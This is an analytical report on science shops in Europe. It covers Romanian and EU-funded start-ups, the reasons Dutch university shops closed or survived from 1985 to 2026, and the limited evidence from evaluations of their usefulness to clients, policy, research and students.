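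Romania's science shops began when an environmental group in the city of Bacău brought a question to Arie Fokkink, who had worked at the Utrecht chemistry shop. Fokkink and Henk Mulder of Groningen obtained a grant from the Dutch foreign ministry, and four shops opened in 1998 and 1999 under the name InterMEDIU. An earlier attempt in the Czech city of Brno had failed. In Romania, the Dutch team won the support of deans and university heads and signed an agreement with each university.

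The Romanian shops also accepted companies and public authorities as clients, because the economy was weak and they had few other ways to get research done. Universities welcomed the shops for their foreign contacts but never funded them. By 2010 the national network had members from more than ten shops. But the coordinator in Iași told Dorland and Jørgensen that most of the work over the previous decade had been voluntary, and that the centre had handled eight requests in the past year. In Bucharest, staff drove to science fairs in their own cars, and relatives helped them.

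Clients were also hard to attract. The Bucharest coordinator found that people doubted whether a free service could be serious. Some voluntary groups were hostile because the science shop network competed with them for grants. No Romanian shop appears on the 2026 list, though some academics may still answer requests as part of their ordinary work.

### What European money paid for

In the late 1990s an official at the European Commission encouraged the Dutch shops to apply for funding together with shops abroad. This led to SCIPAS (1999 to 2001), a project that compared existing shops and prepared an international network. The network, Living Knowledge, began in 2001 on the last day of a conference in Leuven. The Commission promised to support it in that year's action plan on science and society.

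The next projects mostly paid for research and networking. INTERACTS (2002 to 2004) studied how shops, universities and voluntary groups worked together. ISSNET (2003 to 2005) had a €400,000 grant for a website, publications and joint activities, according to *From 'science and society' to 'society in science' through the ISSNET network* on CORDIS, the Commission's research information service. TRAMS (2005 to 2008) developed training materials and paired new shops with experienced ones.

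PERARES spent more directly on new shops. It had 28 partners in 17 countries and supported start-ups in ten places. In each place, a staff member first estimated how many questions local groups might bring and how many students could answer them. The new shop then formed an advisory board and tried a few projects. It looked for permanent funding only in the second half of PERARES, according to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*. The table combines that report, Dorland and Jørgensen's interviews, and the network's list.

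| Start-up | Situation in 2014 | On the network's European list in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dublin | Older programme, now with reliable university funding | Yes |
| Lyon | One and a half posts, national funding for three years | Yes |
| Cyprus | Permanent part of a university, about ten projects | Yes |
| Crete | Two lecturers working as volunteers | Yes |
| Sassari, Sardinia | Association run by university staff | Yes, as a university laboratory |
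| Estonia | No new funding, joining the University of Tartu | Yes |
| Grenoble | No new funding, trying to restart | Yes, under a new name |
| Cambridge | Operating | No |
| Stavanger, Norway | Working with two of the university's schools | No |
| Israel | Unsuccessful, with no funding or access to students | Outside the list's area |

Seven of the ten shops were still on the list, which is a good result for start-up grants if all seven still take requests. Only Lyon and Dublin also appear in the network's recent conference or workshop programmes. Dublin's programme began before PERARES, so Lyon is the clearest case of a shop that started with PERARES money and was still working in 2026, although its operating money had to come from elsewhere.

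PERARES also tried to collect research questions online. Its five debates on nanotechnology drew 27 comments between December 2011 and March 2012, and a later debate on urban food gardens drew four. CORDIS concluded that people were difficult to interest in a topic that scientists had chosen, and that in-person meetings helped.

European grants sometimes supported existing shops as well. At DTU they helped to pay for the second member of staff as the university's contribution shrank, but the shop closed in 2012, halfway through PERARES. In Dublin, the coordinator's job was about to end when a PERARES grant gave the programme time to secure university funding. Student numbers still depended on staffing. They grew from about 800 to 1,300 within two years, then fell to 900 after the programme lost one full-time post.

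Later EU projects focused on teaching, new kinds of host and online tools. EnRRICH, which began in 2015, worked on university curricula. According to CORDIS, SciShops aimed to establish at least ten more shops, some of them in companies, charities and research institutes. The 2026 list includes the consulting firm KPMG in Cyprus and the company SYNYO in Vienna. Both entries probably date from this project, but they do not show that either company still takes questions. InSPIRES built an online platform that the Living Knowledge Network still uses to present its members' work.

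### The network and the count in 2026

When Dorland and Jørgensen studied Living Knowledge in 2014, it had no staff, office, budget or board. Steinhaus ran the website, newsletter and magazine from Bonn, unpaid whenever there was no project grant. About 400 people and organisations subscribed to the mailing list. Around 30 shops had taken part in joint projects, and five to ten did so regularly. New shops valued personal advice from experienced staff more than the manuals on the website.

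The Living Knowledge Network has outlasted the grants that created it. Its contact point is still in Bonn, and it now describes itself as a formal international network. The programme for its eleventh conference, in Gdańsk, had eight rounds of parallel sessions, with speakers from as far away as California and Tunisia. One session was about a shared marketplace for requests to science shops at different universities.

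Its European list had about 65 organisations in 20 countries in March 2026. The Commission had counted more than 60 science shops in Europe in 2001, but comparing the two figures is not a reliable way to measure change. The Commission named France as one of the main countries with science shops, although SCIPAS had found that all the French ones had closed. *Science Shops in Europe* warned that some shops existed only on paper, while other organisations did the same work under different names. In 2004 Germany had 18 "co-operation offices" that served trade unions, and Britain had several community exchange programmes.

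The 2026 list has the same problems. It includes research institutes and a Swedish association for public engagement, but nothing from the United Kingdom, even though Queen's University Belfast takes part in the network's activities. Groningen's five shops share one entry. Another entry is for an online university in Barcelona that plans to open a science shop "in the coming months", with no year given.

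## Why many Dutch shops closed and some survived, 1985 to 2026

By the early 1980s every Dutch university had a science shop, but national policy was already moving away from the idea behind them. After the economic crises of the 1970s, ministers hoped new technology would revive industry, and they thought Dutch companies made too little use of the knowledge in public laboratories. In 1979 a government white paper on innovation recommended that public research institutions serve "the needs of society in general, and business in particular". According to Smit, "knowledge transfer" and "innovation" then gradually replaced "societal relevance" in debates about the use of university research.

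### Transfer points and the 1985 law

The white paper proposed a national network of transfer points, offices that would pass knowledge from universities and state institutes to businesses, especially small and medium-sized ones. The state promised to pay for a few transfer officers at each institution. After five years, the offices had to support themselves through contract research.

The technical university in Eindhoven had tried the idea of a transfer point in 1978. In the first year its committee for business contacts received 140 questions. It set 40 aside, sent 40 to the business studies department in Tilburg and divided the other 60 among institutes. This was much like the work of a science shop, and when later transfer points had trouble starting up, they asked science shop staff for advice. The government's scientific council warned general universities against opening transfer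 points because it thought applied work would harm fundamental research, but most had one within a few years.

A study of transfer points in 1983 and their annual conference in 1984 both called for knowledge transfer to become a legal task of universities. In 1985 the liberal MP Greetje Ouden-Dekkers introduced an amendment to that effect. Universities now had to promote "the transfer of knowledge for the benefit of society" as well as teach and do research. Ouden-Dekkers mentioned science shops in support of the amendment, but emphasized contract research and transfer points more.

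The law removed the government's objection to the Amsterdam shop, that non-commercial advice was not part of a university's official task. But it also ruled out permanent earmarked funding for the new task, on the grounds that knowledge transfer was an integral part of research. The government offered only occasional support, for activities aimed at business. Science shops therefore gained a legal basis but no funding, while the transfer points had both, at least for their first five years.

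The law also left universities free to decide what "society" meant. Caspar de Bok and Henk Mulder observed in *Wetenschapswinkels in de kennissamenleving* (2004) that some people took it to mean working with multinationals and others took it to mean having a good public relations department. De Bok ran the biology shop in Utrecht and Mulder the chemistry shop in Groningen, so both had an interest in a narrower reading. But their complaint fits what happened in Delft, where the university closed its science shop because it thought it already had enough contacts with society, such as schools and industry.

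Many universities asked their science shops to merge with the transfer point or to charge clients as it did. According to Farkas, most shops resisted. The shops in Twente and Maastricht did come under transfer offices for a time and later moved to student affairs. The transfer points eventually closed or merged with other university offices, so serving business did not guarantee survival either.

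### Which shops closed, and when

Farkas counted 33 science shops at 12 universities in 1998, and De Bok and Mulder listed 30 at 10 universities in 2004. The number of universities is the better measure, because Groningen, Utrecht and Eindhoven had 23 of the 30 shops.

| Shop | When it ended | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Zeeland | Probably the 1980s | Start-up money from the education ministry ran out |
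| Leiden | Lost its budget in March 1996, gone by 1998 | The university wanted to concentrate on its "core business" |
| University of Amsterdam, central shop | About 1997 or 1998 | Budget cuts |
| Delft | January 2002 | The long-serving director had died in 2000, and the university was cutting costs |
| University of Amsterdam, chemistry shop | Between 1998 and 2004 | Merged into an environmental consultancy |
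| Eindhoven, electrical engineering shop | Between 2002 and 2004 | Disappeared from the national list |
| Groningen, four of nine shops | Between 2004 and 2025 | Budget cuts, mergers and moves into other units |

Farkas writes that the university had two shops in Amsterdam, a central one and one for chemistry, for more than twenty years. The central shop is missing from Farkas's list for 1998, but it cannot have closed much earlier if both were open for that long. The chemistry shop lasted a few years longer.

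The Zeeland shop, which had started as one of the IMGOs, was the first to close. Its two partner universities, in Wageningen and Rotterdam, were already paying for science shops of their own, and the vocational colleges that might have sponsored it were busy with a reorganisation. Marijke Dohmen, who helped to start it in the public library, told Farkas that finding premises and lobbying for money left her no time to look for clients.

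The table leaves out the Nijmegen shop, although Farkas wrote about its "fall" after the university threatened to close it in 2000 and 2001. De Bok and Mulder still counted it in 2004, under the new name "research and society department".

### Budget cuts

Budget cuts at a science shop mostly remove coordinators, so the students and professors remain but nobody mediates between them and the groups requesting research. De Bok and Mulder blame budget cuts for the losses in Leiden, Delft and Amsterdam. In Rotterdam, cuts in 1997 reduced the shop's budget from 380,000 guilders to 80,000, and it stayed open only because the school of humanities and social sciences gave it an office.

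Good evidence shows that budget cuts led to closures, but a university can cut spending in many places. The Leiden shop had a budget of 800,000 guilders (about €360,000) and was popular with clients and academics. The university board praised it less than a year before withdrawing its funding. The national government had told the university to cut costs, and the administrators decided that their core business was education and research. They also argued that the faculties were already doing socially responsible research, so research groups could take over the shop's work.

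Marja van den Sigtenhorst, one of the coordinators, told Farkas that the decision came as a complete surprise. Staff organised letters from clients and academics, and newspapers published articles. The university responded only by setting up a task force to decide how to spend the shop's research money, about 300,000 guilders, on similar needs. The staff took this as a sign that the shop was finished and began applying for other jobs, which made the shop easier to close. In hindsight, van den Sigtenhorst thought better contacts with the administrators who made policy would have given them some warning.

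Lack of money is a less convincing explanation for why Eindhoven's electrical engineering shop closed. Four students ran it, each paid for six hours a week. In 2000 it spent 13,158 of its 20,750 guilders. It used only 1,225 of the 4,500 guilders set aside for student pay. Farkas attributes part of the low spending to the timing of projects, but the unspent pay may well mean that the shop was short of students.

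### Less time for students and supervisors

Universities later expected students to finish their degrees in four or five years instead of seven. Students who could once take on a client's question as an extra now needed course credit for it, so it became harder to find students for questions that did not suit a course or thesis. Hajo Broersma, a mathematician who helped manage the Twente science shop, told Farkas that it was difficult to fit a project into the normal curriculum and still help the client.

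Companies also competed for the students. Christine Mourits, who did paid work for the Maastricht shop, pointed out that a company would have paid much more. Mourits also thought companies tackled social problems on a larger scale.

The number of students at Dutch universities doubled between 1980 and 2000, from about 175,000 to 350,000, and science shops needed only a small share of them. Shorter degrees probably affected which questions a shop could accept more than how many it could accept, and a shop with good access to courses could adapt.

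Pressure to publish had a similar effect on supervisors. Broersma said that academics had little time for problems that would not lead to a publication. Many clients' questions were of this kind. According to Farkas, biologists and chemists were at first keen to try new methods on soil, water and air samples. They lost interest once the methods became routine, but residents were still worried about pollution. Smit says that stricter research planning in the 1980s also left academics less freedom to take on science shop projects.

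De Bok and Mulder explain that university assessments covered research and teaching in detail but services to society only briefly, so academics got little credit for supervising science shop projects. They proposed that universities reserve a fixed share of their contract income, perhaps 5%, for groups that could not pay.

According to *Science Shops in Europe*, a 2003 study by Joseph Wachelder attributed the Dutch closures partly to stricter study rules, pressure to publish, falling state funding and a changed political climate. The first two reasons are plausible, but most of the evidence comes from interviews, and it does not show how many questions went unanswered because no student or supervisor would take them.

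### A changed political climate

Many of the early students and volunteers shared their clients' political aims. By the 1990s the government had adopted many of these aims, and students felt less urgency about them. This could reduce all three things a science shop needs: questions from activist groups, students' time, and funding from administrators.

Brigit Fokkinga, a former director of the Nijmegen shop, told Farkas how it had tried to adapt. For its first ten years, the shop was close to local protest movements and had an office in the town centre. For the next ten, it survived inside the university by asking for little. It then looked for allies, first joining a department called University and Society, which was too loose a federation to last, and then the communications and marketing department, where it risked losing its identity. After two new members joined the university board,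 the priorities became central control and core business.

Fokkinga was certain that the threat to the shop had nothing to do with the quality of its work, but a former director is not a neutral judge of that. "Political climate" is also a vague explanation, since it can mean the mood of students, cabinet policy or the opinions of two board members. Student mood and cabinet policy were much the same throughout the Netherlands, so they cannot explain why Nijmegen was in trouble in 2001 and Maastricht was not. Staff changes may be part of the answer. Farkas notes that the Delft and Nijmegen shops both became vulnerable after their long-serving directors left, which suggests that the directors' personal contacts had protected the shops.

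### Clients with their own experts, and information online

Pieter van Broekhuizen, who had directed the Amsterdam chemistry shop since 1980, told Farkas in 1998 that unions and environmental groups were developing their own expertise and no longer needed science shops. This would have mattered in Amsterdam, where labour groups had brought 495 of the central shop's 2,285 questions between 1976 and 1985.

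But van Broekhuizen was explaining why the chemistry shop had turned to paid work, and the unions had given a different reason for going elsewhere. In 1981 the national trade union federation complained that its members waited a long time for a project to start and then for the research itself, and that they got better results by approaching the faculties directly. The complaint was about a shortage of researchers, not of questions.

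De Bok and Mulder found in 2004 that science shops still worked for grassroots groups, and that professional organisations now brought them more complex research. A group with its own experts may therefore ask harder questions rather than stop asking. After the shops in Leiden, Delft and Amsterdam closed, former clients also took their questions to the remaining shops, so demand continued.

Several shops closed too early for the internet to be the cause. Leiden, for example, lost its budget in 1996, before most people had internet access. The internet might still have removed the simplest questions, since residents could look up something like the health effects of lead without a coordinator. Leydesdorff and Ward argued in 2005 that the amount of scientific information online had changed the conditions in which science shops worked. But they saw this mainly as a chance to publish results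 more widely, and wrote that the most successful shops struggled to keep up with demand.

Easier access to information has the least support of all the proposed causes. More recent evidence against it comes from Wageningen University & Research's *WUR Science Shop*, an interview from the time of the coronavirus pandemic, in which Lèneke Pfeiffer of the science shop said that the number of questions seemed to have increased.

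### What paid work cost

By the end of the 1980s many shops had relaxed the rule that clients must be unable to pay, partly because universities wanted the shops to earn money and partly because the rule excluded interesting questions. Many groups that worked for social change now had funds, and some companies made products for elderly or disabled people. Bas de Boer told Farkas that the central Amsterdam shop might accept a question from a commercial organisation if the aim really was to solve a social problem.

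Dick Schlüter, the coordinator at Twente, drew up separate criteria for companies, including the product's effect on the environment, the number of jobs in the region and the company's profit margin. When a company wanted the results to stay confidential, Schlüter either wrote one report for the client and another for the press, or delayed publication for a year or two. Such delays weakened the condition that results become public.

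The Amsterdam chemistry shop went much further. Van Broekhuizen and his colleagues had tired of the same questions about polluted soil and factory emissions. A proper answer required an extensive risk assessment and might still not help the client. Van Broekhuizen also thought residents often asked about their health when they wanted an argument for protecting the environment. The staff preferred to change the chemicals that industry used, and they began taking paid work from government, companies and unions. Jobs for chemists were scarce in the 1980s, so the shop could hire professionals cheaply.

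By the late 1990s the shop had four full-time and three part-time researchers. The university provided a quarter of its income, and the rest came from the European Community, Dutch ministries, unions, large environmental groups and multinationals such as Shell and Procter & Gamble. In 1997 the shop classified 250 substances that pharmacy workers handle by the risk they posed, from mild skin irritation to cancer after long exposure. It turned the results into a handbook for pharmacy employees and a brochure for pharmacies throughout the country. A student could hardly have done this in one thesis, and the project probably reached more workers than most free projects did.

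Paid work had several drawbacks. Students became interns who answered the smaller questions. The shop kept its budget confidential, so outsiders could not check how much each funder paid. It still set aside some time for neighbourhood associations and environmental groups, but they no longer determined most of its research. De Boer argued that such a shop was worse at warning society early about new problems. De Boer had long opposed separate departmental shops and was not impartial, but the argument is sound, because companies and ministries pay for research on problems they already recognise, and a worried resident may notice a problem before they do.

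Van Broekhuizen replied that what mattered was to have "your heart in the right place". But after many questions from Farkas about whether the office was still a science shop, van Broekhuizen said he would think again about changing its Dutch name. By 2004 the office had become part of IVAM, the university's environmental consultancy, which concentrated on larger projects, and clients who could not pay had to look elsewhere.

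### How other shops survived

Groningen's chemistry shop faced closure six years before Leiden's. In 1990 the university planned to end its main subsidy, and the chemistry department showed no real interest in taking over. The director, Karin Ree, was due to lose her job on 1 January 1991. Ree campaigned inside the university, while the Wadden Association, an environmental group and frequent client, mobilised support in the region. Municipalities, health departments, politicians and students sent letters, and a local radio station urged listeners to send postcards. The department renewed the funding for four years.

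Clients and academics in Leiden also protested, so public support alone does not explain the different outcome. The Groningen shop had more time to organise, and it did work that other researchers at the university needed. A professor of energy and environmental studies wrote that his group depended on the shop for joint long-term research. The decision also lay with a single department, whose own chemists supported the shop. Ree still wrote for the University of Groningen science shops' annual report for 2025.

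Having several shops probably also helped universities keep the service. A university with a single shop can end the service with one decision, as Leiden and Delft did. In Groningen, one faculty can withdraw its money without closing the other shops. Groningen, Utrecht and Eindhoven, the three universities with the most faculty-based shops, still had at least seven each in 2004. De Bok and Mulder also found that such universities usually employed more science shop staff in total.

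This arrangement did not prevent gradual losses. According to the University of Groningen, budget cuts closed some of its shops, and others merged or became part of other units. The number of shops fell from nine in 2004 to six by April 2023. EU-Citizen.Science (2025), a European platform for citizen science, counted five in May 2025.

Wageningen has a single shop for the whole university, much as Leiden did, and the two had similar budgets in nominal terms. According to Pfeiffer, Wageningen's shop survived because the university's executive board kept paying for it when the government withdrew its funding and many universities stopped offering the service. This funding was probably general university money, since the 1985 law had not allowed an earmarked budget for knowledge transfer.

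The Wageningen shop had 35 to 40 projects under way at the time of the interview and completed 10 to 14 a year. Staff contact each client about three years after a project to ask what came of the results, and Pfeiffer reported that most clients had done something with them. Such answers may help persuade a board to keep funding a shop, though the interview does not include the board's reasons for doing so. A board's praise does not guarantee a shop's survival, since Leiden's board also spoke well of its science shop until shortly before closing it.

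Tilburg tied its shop to research planning. In 1984 the university gave the shop money for long-term projects based on clients' questions. The shop could pay for a six-month preliminary study, which might lead to a PhD proposal. It then usually shared the cost of the PhD researcher with a university department. In 2001 the shop had €135,000 for these projects and eight under way, on subjects ranging from groundwater use in the province of North Brabant to changes in marriage ceremonies. In 2004 *Science Shops in Europe* named Tilburg as the only university whose board systematically used science shop questions in planning research.

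The founders of the Amsterdam shop had wanted something similar. After the union federation's complaint in 1981, the University of Amsterdam set a goal of spending 15% of its research budget, or 120 full-time posts, on socially relevant research. It created a fund with criteria much like those of the science shop, and union representatives had a say in how to spend it. The fund paid for 16 posts. One of its projects, on electronic payment systems, led to 25 reports and articles. The university ended the fund in the budget cuts of 1984 and 1985, just as Tilburg was starting its own programme.

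Tilburg's programme was much smaller, and departments that shared the cost got a PhD researcher who would publish. Pressure to publish made supervisors elsewhere reluctant to help, and Tilburg's arrangement eased that pressure. This may be why the programme lasted longer, although the two universities' finances could also explain the difference.

These cases suggest that national changes made the work harder for every shop, while decisions within each university determined which ones closed. Shorter degrees, pressure to publish and a less sympathetic political climate affected Groningen and Wageningen as well as Leiden and Delft. The survivors had a board or faculty that kept funding them, and those in Groningen and Tilburg also had academics who benefited from the projects. But there are few cases, and most accounts come from science shop staff, who had reason to blame administrators. France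 and Germany lost most of their shops in roughly the same period, so doubts about science shops were not limited to Dutch university boards.

### Dutch shops in 2026

Groningen is the clearest example of a Dutch university with working science shops in 2026. Its latest annual report covers projects from 2025. Wageningen's shop is probably open too, but the figures on its requests and new projects are from 2022.

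The evidence for the other eight universities on de Bok and Mulder's list is much older. In 2004, the Free University of Amsterdam, Twente, Maastricht, Nijmegen and Tilburg had central shops, Rotterdam had one faculty-based shop, and Utrecht and Eindhoven had seven shops each. Utrecht's biology shop began serving the whole science faculty in 2008. None of this proves that a shop is open today, and Pfeiffer's remark that many universities stopped offering the service suggests that several have closed since. A student project office or a centre for citizen science may now do some of the same work at these universities.

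### The Twente Citizen Science Hub

In October 2026 the University of Twente decided to end its Citizen Science Hub, which helps researchers work with members of the public but is not itself a science shop. The hub is part of DesignLab, which is to give up all its research and become a centre for innovation in teaching. Martin ter Denge reported the reactions in *Onbegrip over afstoten onderzoek Designlab* (2026) for U-Today, the university's independent news site.

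The executive board said the university no longer needed a separate centre because public participation already had a broad base in all the faculties. Leiden's administrators had used almost the same argument thirty years earlier. Saskia Baas-Oude Hilbert, the hub's project manager, replied that nobody had yet produced evidence for the board's claim. The university had told staff that their jobs might end, but could not tell them where their projects would go or who would continue the work.

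Baas-Oude Hilbert also feared that citizen science would come to depend on the whims of individual researchers, who do not always have the time, contacts or social skills for it. Working with the public means being available in the evenings and at weekends. A faculty can support public participation without making anyone responsible for handling requests. The board could test its claim by counting the projects with the public that each faculty runs without help from the hub.

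Money does not seem to have been the main reason. The hub received a grant of €400,000 in 2025. Barend van der Meulen, a professor of higher education who works with the hub, believed that the university had a surplus of €17.5 million and blamed a drive to make the university's organisation more uniform. Cristina Zaga, an assistant professor, won more than €3.1 million in late 2025 for a project on healthy and safe neighbourhoods, and said the hub's expertise was one of the reasons she succeeded.

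The province of Overijssel and other regional partners had joined on the understanding that the hub would be permanent. Van der Meulen expected the university would have to transfer the grant-funded work to Saxion, a nearby university of applied sciences, or return the money to the national research council. The university council was due to discuss the plan in December 2026, and van der Meulen hoped it would not agree to it without a good solution for the hub's work.

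## What evaluations since 1987 show about usefulness

A science shop project can be useful in four ways. The client may be able to act on the result, policy or practice may change, science may gain something new, and the student may learn from the work. Evaluations usually focus on what matters most to the shop's host, so university shops tend to look at student learning and courses, and independent shops at client satisfaction.

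A project can be useful in some of these ways but not in others. In 2000 the Danish Cyclists' Federation asked the science shop at the Technical University of Denmark (DTU) how to make cycling more attractive. Two engineering students interviewed cyclists, politicians and traffic planners and made recommendations. Leydesdorff and Ward (2004) report in *Communication of Science Shop Mediation* that the federation used the results in later work, for example in connection with a government grant for cycle paths. The project also helped the students choose their master's thesis topics. But their supervisor did not specialise in traffic and seems to have used nothing from the project in research or teaching.

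### What clients did with the results

The most detailed survey of clients is from ENtRANCE, an EU-funded project on teaching. For *Community Based Research (CBR) Student Projects*, De Marrée, De Donder and colleagues (2019) questioned organisations that had worked with students at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, Wageningen and Lahti University of Applied Sciences in Finland. Brussels and Wageningen have science shops, while organisations in Lahti deal directly with lecturers. The researchers wrote to 222 organisations and interviewed 23 by telephone. They give the number of usable survey responses as 72 in one place and 78 in another.

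| | Brussels | Wageningen | Lahti (no science shop) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations contacted | 90 | 70 | 62 |
| Response rate | 42% | 34% | 26% |
| Average paid staff, in full-time posts | 24 | 1.3 | 34 |
| Research reached the client's goals | 53% | 64% | 44% |
| Research did not reach them | 15% | 32% | 6% |
| Client could not remember | 32% | 5% | 50% |
| Client used results in internal communication | 64% | 77% | 50% |
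| Client used results in policy work or documents | 44% | 45% | 6% |
| Client wrote an article | 31% | 64% | 25% |

Just over half of the organisations that answered the survey said the research had met their goals, but most of those contacted did not answer. In Brussels and Wageningen together, only about a fifth of the organisations contacted confirmed that they had got what they wanted. The true share is probably higher, since some satisfied clients must have ignored the survey, but nobody knows by how much. The survey also covered only projects in which the student had passed, so it left out clients whose student gave up or who never got a student.

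The most common use of the results was to inform the organisation's own staff or members. In interviews, clients also mentioned using them in training materials, brochures, an exhibition and funding applications. These uses are modest, but they may be the kind of help a small charity needs.

Some projects failed to reach the client's goals for reasons other than the research. Of the eight Wageningen clients who gave reasons, four named an internal problem such as lack of time. Three quarters of the surveyed Wageningen organisations relied on volunteers. A third of those interviewed wanted help putting the results into practice or had not yet managed it themselves. In Brussels, the most common complaint was that the results were too limited. One health organisation there, which had worked with the science shop 16 times, found that a master's thesis often did little more than show the need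 for further research. Some Brussels clients had also waited several years for an answer because the shop had more questions than students.

Clients in Lahti seemed just as satisfied without a science shop as clients of the science shops in Brussels and Wageningen. Among those who could remember the outcome, 88% in Lahti said the research had achieved their goals, compared with 78% in Brussels and 67% in Wageningen. This is weak evidence against science shops, because the clients in Lahti were much larger organisations, including some companies, and half of the respondents there had forgotten the outcome. A group of volunteers may not know how to find a lecturer, which an organisation with 34 employees can probably do by itself.

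In the survey of the two science shops' clients, 84% said that the shop added something, and only one client disagreed. But the shops sent the invitations themselves, and people who disliked a shop may have been less inclined to reply to it. Lèneke Pfeiffer, who co-wrote the study, also worked for the Wageningen shop.

### Whether policy or practice changed

Almost half the clients in Brussels and Wageningen say they used results in policy work, which means they cited the research or sent it to somebody, not that a policy changed. Researchers have mostly relied on case studies to find out about actual changes.

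The largest set of evaluated projects comes from INTERACTS. *Democratic Governance through Interaction between NGOs, Universities and Science Shops* (Jørgensen, Hall et al., 2004) analysed 21 projects on the environment or social welfare, run by 16 science shops in six countries. University-based shops had run 12 of them and community-based shops nine. The INTERACTS teams interviewed clients, students, researchers and science shop staff. The study concluded that working with a science shop can improve a client's ability to analyse problems, build networks and provide services, and can influence public discussion.

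The word "can" is important because each national team chose three examples of best practice. These 21 examples show what is possible but not how often it happens, since a shop whose projects mostly failed could still have supplied an excellent one.

Even in this selection, the effects on policy were uneven. Leydesdorff and Ward's 2005 article briefly describes the same cases. A British charity for older people used a student's report as a guide for new coordinators. In Berlin, the science shop kubus helped environmental groups that were going to court over a road tunnel under the Tiergarten park. The research gave them evidence against the city's plans, but construction went ahead. After villagers in Denmark complained about a stinking pond, four biology students tested the water and suggested improvements, but the municipality had still not decided to clean the pond when the article was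 written.

Single student projects may be too small to change policy. Living Knowledge's *Science Shops and policy makers* gives examples of regional and national impact where a shop had combined the knowledge from several smaller projects and brought voluntary groups, researchers and authorities together to discuss it. This takes much more of a coordinator's time than passing on a thesis.

The Amsterdam shop's work with trade unions suggests another obstacle, which is that clients may be unable to get a sound report to anyone who can act on it. In 1978 shop stewards at an AKZO chemical plant in Amsterdam asked the science shop for help because the plant was losing about 50 jobs a year. The shop worked with them on some 13 projects over nearly four years. Its founders concluded that AKZO's international divisions made the decisions about technology and products, while the unions could negotiate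 only with managers who carried them out. The founders then examined 37 alternative plans that unions had proposed for Dutch companies. Every plan responded to a threat, such as closure, that resulted from an earlier decision at a higher level. By then the workers could not propose a feasible alternative technology, even with good help from outside researchers.

Some local questions are easier because it is clear who would have to act on the answers. The University of Groningen reports that its physics shop found errors in noise measurements along the A7 motorway and concluded that the noise wall had to be higher. Its chemistry shop concluded that potato starch factories could and should reduce the stench from their waste water. The university does not report whether anybody raised the wall or changed the factories.

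### What science gained

In 1987, Rob Zaal and Loet Leydesdorff published the first major evaluation, which covered ten years of the Amsterdam shop's influence on university research. They found that about 14% of the shop's reports led to scientific publications. They also described less direct benefits, including better access to data and support for lines of research not yet well established at the university.

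A rate of one report in seven is hard to judge without knowing how often ordinary student theses led to publications at the time. Most theses in any field probably lead to none. The figure also covers only reports, and the shop answered many questions with advice or a referral, so the share of all questions that led to a publication must have been much lower. Leydesdorff had helped found a science shop at the same university, which gave him good access to the records but also a reason to present them favourably.

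The kind of questions asked partly explains the low rate. In the shop's first year, the founders noticed that trade unions almost always asked technical questions about a single situation, which called for a service rather than research. For a union that wants to know whether a solvent is dangerous, a correct answer from a handbook is useful even though it adds nothing to scientific knowledge.

Clients and researchers can also value different parts of the same project. Leydesdorff and Ward point out that researchers may gain access to a new field or a difficult problem of method, while clients mainly want the findings. Staff at a Danish day-care centre with about 50 children wanted to buy organic fruit and vegetables locally and store them. Two DTU students travelled to Sweden to look at a kind of igloo used for storage, and recommended one. They published an article in a magazine on practical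 ecology, and the magazine later printed instructions for building such a store. Their supervisor, who specialised in organic food, drew on the results for a 2002 book he wrote with two colleagues on organic catering in the Nordic countries. The cyclists' project at the same shop had no such effect on research, and the most obvious difference is that its supervisor worked on other subjects.

Hende and Jørgensen studied effects of this kind more widely for the EU project SCIPAS, in *The impact of science shops on university research and education* (2000). They sent a questionnaire to science shops, then interviewed staff at nine university-based shops and one university researcher. They looked for conditions that help a shop influence teaching and research, and did not find that any one model was best. However, they chose the nine shops because these had already reported some influence. They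 could not tell which conditions made the difference without also studying shops that had no influence, since those might have had the same conditions. Jørgensen coordinated the DTU shop, and almost all the interviewees worked for science shops.

Journals contain very little evidence on usefulness. For a systematic review published in 2021, members of the EU project InSPIRES searched eight databases for articles on science shops in English, French or Spanish. They found 94 articles and kept 26 after removing duplicates and irrelevant ones. Only five of these examined impact, and only one reported the results of a science shop project. *Presentation of the InSPIRES Open Platform, Impact Evaluation Methodology and Online Tool* (Gresle and Jimeno, 2021) summarises the result as a clear lack of empirical studies on impact.

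The review's search was too narrow to show that science shops have contributed almost nothing to science. It left out publications in Dutch, the language of the country with the most science shops, and all project reports, so it missed most of the SCIPAS and INTERACTS evaluations. It also missed articles that did not use the term "science shop", and a researcher who turns a client's question into a journal article has little reason to mention where the question came from. The reviewers could not find any of the publications counted by Zaal and Leydesdorff, probably for these reasons.

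### What students learned

Because teachers grade the students' work for credit, it is easier to show that students learned something than that the research affected policy. Several students in the INTERACTS cases gained more than that. An Austrian student who had studied government subsidies for families got a job in the university department, and another student on the project published an article with the supervisor. A Romanian student won a faculty prize for a thesis on waste water from yeast production. Some of Lahti's clients told De Marrée and colleagues that students had gained summer jobs or further projects through the collaboration.

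It is less clear that the science shop caused this success. Seven of the nine Brussels clients interviewed described many of the students as strongly motivated by the topic. Students who choose a harder project for an outside group might have won prizes anyway. To separate the effect of the science shop from that of motivation, an evaluator would have to compare science shop students with equally motivated students who wrote ordinary theses.

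Clients could observe some of the students' skills better than supervisors could. In Brussels, 16% of the surveyed clients were unhappy with their contact with the student. Several said in interviews that students reported to the supervisor but forgot to update the client. The science shop therefore asked clients whether they wanted an extra meeting halfway through the project. Nearly half wanted it as a rule, and a similar share wanted it only if problems arose. The shop planned to introduce the meeting in 2019.

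### Why the effect is still unknown

No known evaluation compares groups that received help from a science shop with similar groups that did not. Lahti comes closest, but its clients also received research from students. Evaluators therefore cannot tell what would have happened without that help. The cyclists' federation might have got its grant with some other report, and residents determined enough to approach a university may also be good at persuading a council.

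Many of the evaluators worked for the science shops or had helped to found them. Insiders know why a project failed, for example because a student fell ill or the question was bad. But they depend on continued funding, and they often choose which cases to evaluate. INTERACTS tried to correct for this by commissioning Leydesdorff and Ward to examine its 21 cases from outside. They took names and other clues from the draft case studies and searched for them in citation indexes, library catalogues, newspapers and websites.

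Several science shops objected that they did not recognise their work in the results. Leydesdorff and Ward replied that the case studies already covered the internal view, and Leydesdorff had ties to the movement himself. The objection has some merit, because an online search in 2003 would miss a changed routine in a care home or a conversation with an official, so a lack of online traces does not prove that a project had no effect.

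Earlier EU projects had produced questionnaires and checklists for evaluation, but according to Gresle and Jimeno, science shops struggled to use them systematically, apparently for lack of time and money. InSPIRES then developed an online tool with 16 short questionnaires. Clients, students, researchers and coordinators each answer one at the beginning, middle and end of a project, and another six months later. This improves on evaluations that ask only researchers. But some of the 80 people InSPIRES interviewed about science shops warned that effects may take years to appear.

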